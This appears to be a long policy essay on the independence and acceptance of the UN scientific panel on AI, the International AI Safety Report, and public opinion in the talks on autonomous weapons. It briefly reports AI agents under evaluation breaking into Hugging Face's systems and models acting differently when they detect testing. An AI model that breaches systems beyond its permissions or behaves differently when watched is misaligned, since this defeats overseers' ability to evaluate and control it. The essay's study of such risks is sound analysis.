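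Chang, Heinzel and Nielson, in *The Financial Consequences of International Organization Legitimacy*, studied whether people would give money to an international organisation, not just say they had confidence in it. They distinguished between legitimacy based on procedure, on performance and on shared norms. Their experiments involved more than 22 million Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom. Dellmuth and Tallberg report that appeals to legitimacy had only a limited effect on donations. People might well accept an inspectorate's findings without wanting to pay for it, but the result is still a reason not to expect a small rise in stated confidence to lead to much action.

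### The public, officials and scientists

An international body's design is likely to matter to the public mainly where it is visible. Most people will not read an inspectorate's rules on evidence, but they may notice who runs it. In experiments in Brazil and France, described in the 2025 review, Chinese leadership within the UN damaged the organisation's perceived legitimacy more than American leadership did. Choosing a head from a country that neither side regards as a rival might therefore increase public confidence more than detailed procedural rules would.

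Officials are better placed than the public to notice an international organisation's procedures, because they sit in the meetings and have to use the reports. In surveys, people in leading positions who are more satisfied with how democratic, effective and fair an organisation is also tend to consider it more legitimate. This is only a correlation, and they may rate an organisation highly because they already like it. Elites also generally support international organisations more than citizens do, according to research described in Stanford Social Innovation Review.

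But interests and party loyalties still influence officials who know the procedures. In February 2011, less than six months after the InterAcademy Council's review, the US House of Representatives voted by 244 to 179 to stop funding the IPCC. Tone can also influence officials. Brutger, Clark and Zvobgo found that angry rhetoric about leaving international organisations lowered support for the World Trade Organization (WTO) among policymakers and the American public, whatever the substance of the complaint.

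Design therefore probably matters most to officials who have not already taken a side. At the 2015 Paris climate conference, governments asked the IPCC for a special report on warming of 1.5 °C, so they evidently still found the panel useful. But openness can have drawbacks for these officials. After the WTO began releasing documents faster in 2002, newspapers covered it more, and the coverage affected how its staff reported disagreements between members. Governments that expect their arguments to appear in the press may say less in meetings.

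The details of design matter directly to *scientists*, because they do the work and put their names to it. They can tell whether reviewers are competent and whether authors answer criticism, and a glaciologist traced the 2035 date to its source. None of the experiments described here tested scientists, but the IPCC's experience suggests that they can be patient with an institution they know. In early 2010, at the height of the crisis and before any reform, the IPCC received about 3,000 author nominations for its next assessment, compared with about 2,000 for the previous one. Governments and other organisations made those nominations, so the figure reflects their loyalty too.

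Scientists and informed officials can also share their judgement of an international organisation with the public. In the studies that Dellmuth and Tallberg review, people were more willing to believe what governments and civil society groups said about an international organisation than what the organisation said about itself. An AI inspectorate that wanted the public to know its tests were sound would do best to convince outside specialists and let them tell the public.

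## Whether the UN's scientific panel on AI can be independent and accepted

No international AI inspectorate exists, so the UN scientific panel is the closest real test of whether good design can make a new body both independent and accepted. The panel has an easier task than an inspectorate would, because its 40 members review existing research and do not need companies or governments to grant them access. The members have been in office for less than a year, so most of the evidence concerns how governments set up the panel and how people reacted to its first report.

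### Founding and appointment

Governments decided to create the panel in September 2024, as part of a UN agreement called the Global Digital Compact, and began negotiating its terms the following January. According to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, the draft of June 2025 added an explicit limit to non-military AI. Governments kept that limit in resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The main rules are these:

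- The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, giving "due consideration" to governments' nominations. The General Assembly appoints them for three years.
- No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees are ineligible.
- The panel publishes one report a year, which should be relevant to policy without prescribing any, and may add shorter briefs on particular subjects.
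- Candidates disclose all their conflicts of interest when nominated, and members continue to do so.
- Governments, companies and foundations may give money, provided the contributions are public.

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, but the speeches recorded in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* show that governments wanted different things from it. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, stressed scientific independence. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, wanted those countries fully included, and warned that the bloc had been flexible in the negotiations but had not given up its priorities.

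The open call drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, so about one applicant in 65 got a place. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres called this an independent review in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*.

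On 12 February 2026 the United States insisted on a recorded vote on the list of panel members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that 117 states voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not record a vote.

The American delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and said the UN should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel has no regulatory power, and two of its 40 members are American. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, saying the nominee had close links to Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank.

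A strict rule on conflicts of interest might have satisfied Ukraine, but no improvement in the panel's procedures could resolve the American complaint, which was about whether the UN should do this work at all.

Some of the panel's supporters also attached conditions. The British delegate said that trust in the panel's independence and rigour was essential to its legitimacy, apparently in the empirical sense of being accepted as legitimate. He asked the members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreement, and to publish what they agreed. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue".

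The members first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern AI, and Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after that first meeting.

### What governments chose, and what they left open

Tony Oweke negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries before joining the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (June 2026), he sees the panel's main difficulty as the tension Cash and colleagues described between credible findings and findings that governments can use.

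The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, seek both independence and acceptance by giving governments a large but defined role. Governments help choose the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers, while experts assess the evidence and write the reports. A plenary of all member states also sets the rules of procedure. This slows the work. An assessment takes six to seven years at the IPCC and three at IPBES, and Oweke notes that approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more political.

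AI changes too fast for a six-year cycle, so governments asked the new panel for a report every year. They also tried to keep it independent of three possible sources of influence.

The panel's distance from governments was the most contentious issue. Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose administrative link to the panel and a bigger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed anything that might let governments influence it. Oweke had represented one side in this argument, though the account presents both.

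There was much wider agreement that the panel should keep its distance from companies. Industry funds much of AI research, and Oweke argues that this favours commercial applications over the study of AI's effects on society.

Governments also wanted to keep the panel at a distance from the UN itself, because UN agencies compete for donors' money and for control of AI as a subject. Oweke says governments did not want the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat and preferred to draw on all the UN agencies that work on AI. The office nevertheless coordinates the secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO. The UN Scientific Panel on AI states that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that the UN does not review or approve its findings.

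Governments agreed on little else, and Oweke describes the resolution they adopted as vague. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must therefore both write and apply the panel's rules.

| Choice | Climate and biodiversity panels | UN scientific panel | What the UN panel gains | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Three to seven years per assessment | A report every year, and briefs in between | Findings that are still current | Time for outsiders to catch errors |
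| Questions | Governments help to choose them | Members choose, within the non-military limit | Freedom to take up awkward subjects | Assurance that officials need the answers |
| Approval | Governments approve the summaries | Members approve their own text | Protection from governments that want to soften a finding | Governments' commitment to the findings |
| Rules of procedure | All member states decide | The panel's own officers decide | Speed, and fewer openings for political interference | The authority of rules that states have accepted |

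Whether governments must approve a report line by line probably matters most for its acceptance. Five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden call this approval the IPCC's sharpest independence problem (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). But a government that has negotiated and accepted a sentence can't easily claim later that the scientists made it up. The UN panel doesn't need this approval, so it can publish a finding that no government likes, but any government can then ignore it.

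The panel is also closer to governments than the table suggests. In its preliminary report, it offered to take on new tasks set by member states, which would let them suggest questions. Governments can also end its work. When the General Assembly reviews the Global Digital Compact, in the session that opens in September 2027, it may decide under the resolution whether the panel continues.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* recommended a different design, with a main committee of experts who had no direct ties to industry or government. An advisory council would have approved their appointment. Up to three people with industry ties could have joined each working group, so the panel could have used company researchers' knowledge while keeping them off the main committee.

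### The members' ties

The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* lists four members whose main posts are at large American technology firms: Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta, and Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce, who is also a professor at Stanford. Other members have commercial ties elsewhere. Jian Wang founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and now directs a Chinese laboratory, and Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing. The Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, is a managing director at Sberbank and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

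None of this breaks the rules. The resolution allows up to two members from any one company and sets no limit for the industry as a whole. It bars UN employees but not company employees or government advisers. The four company employees cannot outvote the other thirty-six members, and a panel with nobody from the leading companies would know less about their models. But one of the four could draft a passage about an employer's products. The resolution does not require members to step aside in such cases, as many scientific bodies do.

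The panel's funding raises similar questions. Tucker and colleagues note that the preliminary report names as donors the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. The panel did not give amounts or conditions, or separate cash from in-kind support. Tucker and colleagues say this is not evidence of capture. They also follow their own advice on disclosure. Virginia Dignum disclosed having served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, and their publisher, Tech Policy Press, disclosed that it had also received Omidyar money.

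The accusations became more serious in September. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for the British newspaper Byline Times, Ahmed (2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed companies it assessed, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The headline named OpenAI and Anthropic.

The members' jobs and the donors' names are documented, and according to Ahmed, the UN has conceded that conflicts of interest exist. But the claim that any of this changed what the panel wrote would be an inference. A conflict of interest gives someone a reason to be biased, so institutions manage conflicts before they know whether any bias has resulted. To show actual influence, a critic would need further evidence, such as a draft that became milder after a member or donor intervened.

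The panel's first brief, issued four days before Ahmed's article appeared, is some evidence of its independence. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) examines an incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It concludes that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. A panel anxious to please OpenAI's backers would be unlikely to choose this subject. This is weak reassurance, though, because money can influence which risks a panel studies as well as how kindly it treats a company.

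### What the UN does about conflicts

In its published response to doubts about the panel's independence, the UN says that members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose every financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict. The resolution does require this, but it does not say who reads the declarations, what they should do if they find a problem, or whether the public may see them. In July, Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the preliminary report.

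Three other bodies handle their experts' declarations of interest in different ways. The European Medicines Agency puts them in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. The IPCC keeps individual forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The IPCC's example suggests that a panel can handle declarations respectably without publishing them. The UN panel most needs someone other than the member concerned who can judge a declaration and act on it.

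Publication would help with suspicions that a private committee can't settle, and Tucker and colleagues also recommend it. They want donors to pay into a common pool so that nobody can link one government's money to one report. They also want the scientists clearly separated from a secretariat based in an office with its own policy agenda.

The AI for Good Global Commission illustrates the worry about the UN's other interests. The UN and the ITU were preparing its first meeting in July, as the panel's preliminary report came out. Common Dreams reported that Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, would co-chair the commission, whose other members include the head of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic. The ITU helped choose the members of a panel that is meant to keep its distance from companies, and it supplies staff to the panel's secretariat. It also convenes a commission that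 includes leaders of some of those companies. These overlaps don't show that the ITU steers the panel's science, but they give outsiders a reason to ask that the separation be put in writing.

### What the panel found about evidence and trust

The *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) centers on an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make major decisions about AI, but it may be too late to act by the time they have it.

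The panel also described why the existing evidence is hard to trust:

- The companies that build advanced models design most of the safety tests for them, and government experts mainly see the results the companies choose to share. Assurance of safety therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill".
- Some models may recognise when someone is testing them and behave differently, so even an honest test can mislead.
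- Users tend to take confident wording as a sign that an answer is reliable, although producing fluent text is easier for a model than producing true text.
- Institutions that could assess models independently are still "embryonic".

If this is right, calibrated trust in AI companies is barely possible at present, because the companies decide what evidence there is about them. The panel pointed to the independent testing of medicines and aircraft as an example to follow, and noted that some methods of looking for hidden behaviour in an AI model would require companies to give outside evaluators deeper access.

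Tucker and colleagues object that the panel relied on the kind of evidence it had just criticised, such as benchmark scores and estimates of how fast AI agents are improving, without explaining how it corrected for the source. They are right that it should have explained this. But the panel's mandate is to synthesise existing research, and it has no laboratory to produce better evidence. Amandeep Singh Gill, the head of the UN's digital office, overlooked that limit when the report came out, describing the realities in it as "independently verified" in a release from the UN Scientific Panel on AI (2026). The panel had done useful work in reviewing other people's findings, but it had not verified them.

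The report also contains little about disagreement, though the panel is supposed to document it. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member "is expected to endorse every single point". Forty experts from different fields presumably disagreed about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe or how much it will affect jobs, and a government would want to know how many were on each side. Tucker and colleagues ask the panel to set out competing views and how strong the evidence is for each.

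The biggest gap for AI security is that governments kept military AI and autonomous weapons out of the report. The panel took this limit to also exclude malicious uses of chemistry and biology, so far as they concern the military. The panel can examine criminals' use of AI in cyberattacks and the danger that people lose control of AI agents. A government will need another source to learn whether a rival's armed forces can trust their own targeting software.

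### How people received it

The United States objected before the panel had written anything, and the report gave it little reason to change its mind. China has been friendlier. It supported the panel in February, and *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, presented the findings without criticism and quoted both co-chairs. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) also treated the report as the official product of a high-level form of cooperation. But polite coverage is easy for Beijing because the panel has asked nothing of it, so a finding that criticised a Chinese company would better test its support.

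*Developing countries* had asked for a panel that took their needs seriously, and the report discusses those needs at length. The panel observed that most of the world's roughly 7,000 languages are poorly served by AI, and that countries using foreign models may gain access to AI while losing practical control over it. An article on Tech Policy Press agreed with this diagnosis but criticized a global AI fund, which it called the panel's proposed response. The panel had written only that several kinds of financing, including the fund proposed by Secretary-General Guterres, "may help". Still, since the panel values its distance from the UN, it might have been wiser to leave out his project.

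*Researchers and critics* mostly accepted that the panel should exist but disputed its choices. Tucker and colleagues thought it gave too much attention to advanced models and catastrophic risk, and too little to the harm existing systems do. They noted that these priorities match the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, and that the panel did not explain how it ranked its subjects. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, agreed with a line in the report that attributes most harm to decisions about how to design and deploy AI, but thought the report as a whole hid the people who make those decisions.

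These criticisms conflict with what governments have asked for. Including more views on existing harms could please researchers and many developing countries, but a longer list of topics would leave less time to check each one before the annual deadline. Oweke expects the panel's decisions about its methods before its first full report to determine whether it gains authority.

### The International AI Safety Report

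Besides the UN panel, a group of experts led by Bengio also reviews research on AI for governments. It writes the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit. The UK government published the interim version, and the first full report followed in January 2025, before the Paris summit. A second edition came out in 2026. About 30 governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated advisers to comment on the first full report, but the writers had the final say.

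The Safety Report has a narrower subject, the risks of advanced general-purpose AI, and did not need a vote in the General Assembly. This let its writers start sooner and concentrate on a question that matters for security. But they depend more on one government, and countries that were not invited have less reason to see the report as theirs. In the General Assembly, 117 countries voted for the UN panel's members. The panel covers AI's benefits and its effects on poorer countries, but has to fit these subjects into a yearly report.

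The UN panel's report and the Safety Report are also less independent than they look. Bengio led both projects, and the UN panel cites the Safety Report to support its claim that assurance of safety depends on developers' goodwill. A government that reads this claim in both reports has therefore read one assessment twice. The account of METR's work at Anthropic suggests that the claim is still well supported, but the agreement between the reports is weaker evidence for it than it seems.

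In the blog post *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) accepts that each of Bengio's roles may be properly governed, but asks who checks how they fit together. Britain announced in April 2025 that it planned to give Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, a £720,000 contract without competitive tender. The government's first justification was its "unique relationship" with Bengio as chair of the Safety Report. Bengio also leads a research project funded by a British programme and has joined that programme's advisory board. The UN's disclosure rule is broad enough to cover such roles, and published declarations would let readers see whether Bengio had listed them.

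### What would count as success by 2027

The full report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, according to the UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The General Assembly can consider the panel's future from September 2027, so governments will probably judge it on one full report and a few briefs. The table lists some tests that governments and others could apply, several adapted from the recommendations of Tucker and colleagues.

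| Test | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures | The panel publishes how it selects evidence and settles disagreements | Readers still see only a "broad consensus" |
| Interests | A committee reviews declarations, and members step aside when their employers are involved | The UN still relies on disclosure that nobody outside can check |
| Funding | Donors' amounts and conditions are public, or the money goes into a pool | The public knows only the donors' names |
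| Findings | Some conclusions are unwelcome to donors, members' employers or powerful governments | The report avoids anything that would offend them |
| Use | Governments rely on the findings when they write laws or negotiate | Delegates praise the report and do nothing with it |
| Renewal | The Assembly continues the panel and leaves the text to its members | The panel lapses, or governments demand to approve what it writes |

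The panel largely controls whether it meets the first two tests, so it has little excuse for failing them. Governments and the UN decide its funding and renewal. A second American vote against the panel should not count as a failure, given the reason for the first. It would be more worrying if countries that voted for the panel in February stopped defending it.

The hardest case to judge would be a renewal that let governments approve the panel's summaries, as they do at the IPCC. Governments might then take the findings more seriously, but the panel might lose its speed and its freedom to criticise them. For AI security, speed is probably worth more than the added government support. The panel published its brief on the Hugging Face break-in within months of the incident, which would have been difficult if governments had negotiated each line.

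Public opinion is a poor measure of the panel's independence or acceptance, because few people will have heard of the panel by 2027. How governments dispute its findings would be a more useful sign. If the Chinese or US government disliked a finding and responded with its own evidence, it would be treating the panel as a scientific body.

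## Whether public opinion changes what governments agree to

Governments decide almost everything in these talks, including whether the UN scientific panel will continue. Public opinion can therefore shape an international agreement only by changing what governments do. If governments follow public opinion, a limit on AI that people in many countries want should eventually appear in a document their governments sign.

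Among the uses of AI, autonomous weapons are the best test of whether public opinion changes what governments agree to. These weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots", select and attack targets without further human intervention. Pollsters have asked about them in many countries since 2017, and diplomats have discussed them at the UN since 2014.

### How opinion could reach a negotiation

Elections are the most direct way for the public to influence what governments agree to, but voters have one vote for everything they care about. Suppose 60% of voters want a ban on autonomous weapons, but only 2% would change parties to get it and 3% would change parties to prevent it, perhaps because they work in arms factories. A politician looking for votes will side with the 3%. Elections also give voters no influence on a subject if the main parties agree about it, or if the elections are not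 free.

*Ratification* gives legislators some influence over treaties, mostly the power to block them. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators voting must approve a treaty. The 17 least populous states have about 7% of the population but 34 senators, enough to block a treaty. In 1999 the Senate rejected a nuclear test ban treaty that large majorities of Americans supported in polls. Leaders can avoid the legislature by reaching an informal understanding, as Trump and Xi did on AI.

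Campaigns organise people who would otherwise only answer opinion polls. They also brief small delegations and propose wording. They tend to make the most progress with governments that already partly agree, and the least with governments that suppress protest or consider the weapon under discussion vital.

Governments may also act before anyone has complained because they fear a backlash. This fear influences officials only if they expect people to find out what they did, and the public may never learn, for example, that software chose the target of an air strike.

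### The polls and the talks

The market research company Ipsos has run a series of polls for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The campaign's *Global poll shows 61% oppose Killer Robots* reports that 56% of respondents in 23 countries opposed the use of autonomous weapons in January 2017, and 61% in 26 countries in December 2018. Ipsos' *Global Survey Highlights Continued Opposition to Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2021) also found 61% opposed, among 20,505 adults in 28 countries, with 21% in favour. Human Rights Watch (2021), a co-founder of the campaign, said such concerns were "telling political leaders to act now".

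At a UN meeting in November 2018, Russia, Israel, South Korea and the United States said they would not support negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Amnesty International USA noted that majorities in three of those countries opposed such weapons. The table shows the polls alongside what governments did, including their votes on the December 2024 General Assembly resolution described by Human Rights Watch (2024).

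| Country | Public view of autonomous weapons | Government's position |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 74% opposed (2018) | Against treaty negotiations in 2018 |
| Turkey | 73% opposed (2020) | Abstained on the 2024 resolution |
| China | 60% opposed (2018) | Abstained on the 2024 resolution |
| Russia | 59% opposed (2018) | Against treaty negotiations in 2018 and binding rules in 2026 |
| United States | 52% opposed (2018) | Against treaty negotiations in 2018 and binding rules in 2026 |
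| India | 56% in favour (2020) | Abstained on the 2024 resolution |

Of the governments on this list, only India's could claim majority support for its caution. South Korea and Turkey had the largest majorities against the weapons, yet their governments were also cautious. The figures for China, India, Russia and Turkey are rough because the samples there were more urban, educated or affluent than the population.

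The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particularly harmful arms. Its members decide by consensus, so any one government can block a decision. From 2024 the Netherlands, which chaired the expert group, drafted and revised possible elements of an agreement. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later the number had risen to more than 70, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

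A review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed that it launch negotiations on rules to keep weapons under human control. The United States wanted five more years of expert work towards a non-binding text. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports the US arguments that the laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, that states can update non-binding rules faster, and that autonomy can make attacks more precise and spare civilians.

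At the conference, which ended on 21 November, states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord on killer robots by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reported that about 100 countries had wanted binding rules. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reported that Russia's opposition had weakened the result.

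ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" while acknowledging that some would view it less favorably. The majority got a shorter deadline than the Americans had proposed, and a binding treaty is still possible. But the opponents gave up little, because they can refuse again in 2028.

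### What campaigners, states and the public contributed

Campaigners kept raising autonomous weapons with governments for more than a decade and paid for much of the polling on the subject. By September 2026 it was hard to separate the campaign from the states that agreed with it. That month one campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, sponsored a forum in New York with six governments, the Red Cross and the UN human rights office. The institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that ministers and UN officials at the forum called for negotiations to begin in November.

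States supplied the draft and cast the votes. The draft probably helped win new supporters, since a government can more easily endorse a text it has read than a general demand for a treaty.

A separate contribution from public opinion is harder to find. Poll averages hardly changed between 2018 and 2020, while the number of states ready to negotiate grew by more than two-thirds between September 2025 and September 2026. Something other than a change in opinion probably caused this growth, such as the Dutch draft or the spread of drones in Ukraine and elsewhere.

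In October 2019 the polling company YouGov asked people in ten European countries, including Belgium and Ireland, whether their government should work towards an international ban on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2019) reported that 73% said yes, and that none of the ten governments was working for new international law on the weapons. By 2026 Belgium and Ireland were among the seven countries asking for negotiations. Their citizens had largely wanted this for years, so public support may have been necessary for the change but not enough to cause it.

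Public pressure is much less likely to succeed when agreement requires consensus. Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour of a binding treaty and about a dozen against. If public pressure had an independent 90% chance of winning over each of 12 opponents, the chance of winning over all of them would be 0.9¹², or about 28%. If the chance for each were 50%, the chance of winning over all 12 would be about one in 4,000. In practice, the opponents watch each other, so one change of position might lead to others, but a single remaining opponent could still block agreement.

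### Landmines and nuclear weapons

States that want a treaty can leave a forum where others block it. In *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026), the Future of Life Institute urges them to do so on autonomous weapons and says that most states and the public want legal rules. Campaigners have two precedents for leaving a blocked forum.

In May 1996 a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to restrict anti-personnel landmines but not to ban them. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one separately, and worked closely with the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. The final negotiation, in Oslo, allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. When the United States asked for exceptions, the others refused, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan did not join.

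In July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at a UN conference, and the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the treaty. Beatrice Fihn, who led the campaign, now runs Lex International, which commissioned Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024).

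The landmine treaty achieved more without the major powers than the nuclear treaty has. Its members destroyed tens of millions of their own mines, which protected people in many countries even though the United States and Russia had not signed. The nuclear treaty has not removed any warheads, because no member had any. A ban on autonomous weapons without the leading military powers would achieve more than the nuclear treaty but less than the landmine treaty. It could stop smaller armies from buying the weapons and embarrass companies that sell them, but a member at war with Russia would still face Russian autonomous weapons.

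Fear of a country that never joined has already damaged the landmine treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, withdrew in 2025 and early 2026 after large majorities in their parliaments voted to leave. Public support can help create a ban, but elected representatives may abandon it once they feel threatened by a country outside it.

### The American elections of 2026

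Americans were worried about AI when they voted in November 2026. The Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, but Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, an analysis for the publication Transformer, that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

In an NBC exit poll cited in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This doesn't show that AI changed how they voted, since someone who has always voted Democratic can truthfully call AI a major factor. The question also combined AI with data centres, which many people oppose because of their electricity bills.

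Voters had more influence when they voted on the issue directly. By Gage's count, 40 of 41 local measures on data centres went against the industry. Hashim quotes a warning from Goldman Sachs that temporary bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data centre capacity. Local votes could therefore slow the building of advanced AI, which no international agreement has yet done.

The US election campaign treated AI mostly as a domestic issue. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found that Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account in 136 races for Congress or governor. The most common theme linked the companies to the cost of living or to corruption in Washington, and others included protecting children and the use of AI to deny health care. The report's list gives little sign that candidates were competing over treaties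 or weapons. Tech Oversight is an advocacy group that wants Democrats to campaign on holding technology companies to account.

Voters have less influence over foreign policy. Trump stays in office until January 2029 and decides what American diplomats may accept. Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats, which is 11 short of the 67 needed to approve a treaty if every senator votes. The new Congress can still hold hearings and attach conditions to military spending.

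The elections may affect policy more by making politicians fear a backlash than by changing who holds seats. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, argues that voters backed limits on AI and that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver them (Trahan, 2026). If enough of her colleagues agree, they will act as if AI had decided votes, whether or not it did. Domestic laws on testing and reporting would probably come first. These laws would also give American negotiators something to offer, since it is easier to promise another country what American companies must already do.

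### The gap between elites and citizens

Diplomats and ministers may view international organisations differently from their citizens. In research published in 2022, Dellmuth, Scholte, Tallberg and Soetkin Verhaegen surveyed the general public and people in leading positions in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States about their confidence in six organisations, including the UN, the IMF and the WHO. Those in leading positions had more confidence than the public in all six organisations and in four of the five countries. Differences in social status, political values, attachment to the wider world and trust in domestic institutions helped explain the gap.

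Several governments seem to be less keen than their citizens on international rules for autonomous weapons, even though the people running them have confidence in the UN as an organisation. That confidence evidently does not make a government willing to accept a limit on its own armed forces.

Public doubts about the UN could still affect the talks. Officials who know about these doubts may assume that citizens would also reject binding rules made there. That may be a mistake, because Lundgren and Tallberg found that people can want rules without trusting those who would write them. But citizens with little confidence in the UN may be slow to punish a government that ignores it.

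### Two readings of the record

On one reading, governments are ignoring a clear public wish. Majorities in most of the countries polled have opposed autonomous weapons since 2017, mainly for moral reasons. Two-thirds of opponents in the 2020 poll said machines should not be allowed to kill.

On the other reading, public opposition is too weak to change what governments agree to. Two-thirds of the opponents is only about 40% of everyone polled. Others raised concerns that a government could try to address, such as technical failures or a lack of accountability. Ipsos also asked only how people felt about the use of the weapons in war, not whether their own country should give them up if an enemy kept them.

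Newer research gives some support to this second reading. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, in January 2026. They asked how appropriate six military uses of AI were, from analysing satellite images to destroying enemy units without human intervention. People in every country rated that last use the least appropriate.

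Opposition to it did not extend to military AI in general. The best predictor of support across the six uses was belief that AI benefits society, followed by readiness to use military force. People who saw greater risks in AI were, unexpectedly, more supportive of its military use, perhaps because they thought their country must not fall behind. Jungherr and colleagues call public opinion "conditionally permissive". A government that keeps a human nominally in charge could probably make extensive military use of AI before most of its citizens objected.

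Each reading may be right about some countries. Russians have no safe way to make their government act on their wishes, however strong those are. Americans could, but the 2018 majority was small and few candidates had reason to raise the subject. About three-quarters of Americans backed limits on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance in a March 2026 poll for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). By then, the Pentagon had barred Anthropic's model because the company would not allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. South Korea is the most puzzling case because it is a democracy where nearly three-quarters of people opposed the weapons.

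Researchers could tell the two readings apart by looking for results like these:

| Test | If governments ignore a clear wish | If the wish is too weak |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that a ban might cost soldiers' lives, or that Russia would not join | Most still want the ban | Support drops sharply |
| Ask voters to choose between candidates who differ on autonomous weapons and on taxes, health and other subjects | The candidate's view of the weapons changes many votes | The other subjects decide nearly all votes |
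| Follow a democratic government's popularity after the press reports that it blocked a treaty | The government loses support and keeps blocking | Its popularity does not change |

A third possibility is that politicians do not know what their voters want. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson tested this in New Mexico in 2008. They polled people about a state spending proposal and sent the local results to a random half of the legislators, who became more likely to vote as their constituents wished. Researchers could repeat the experiment with autonomous weapons. If legislators changed their positions, campaigners would do better to poll each constituency than to publish another global average of public opinion.

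A more public test may come in 2028. If the CCW fails again and the majority starts a separate negotiation, democracies such as South Korea will have to choose publicly between joining it and staying with the military powers. Voters could then judge that choice, and researchers could study whether many of them cared about it.
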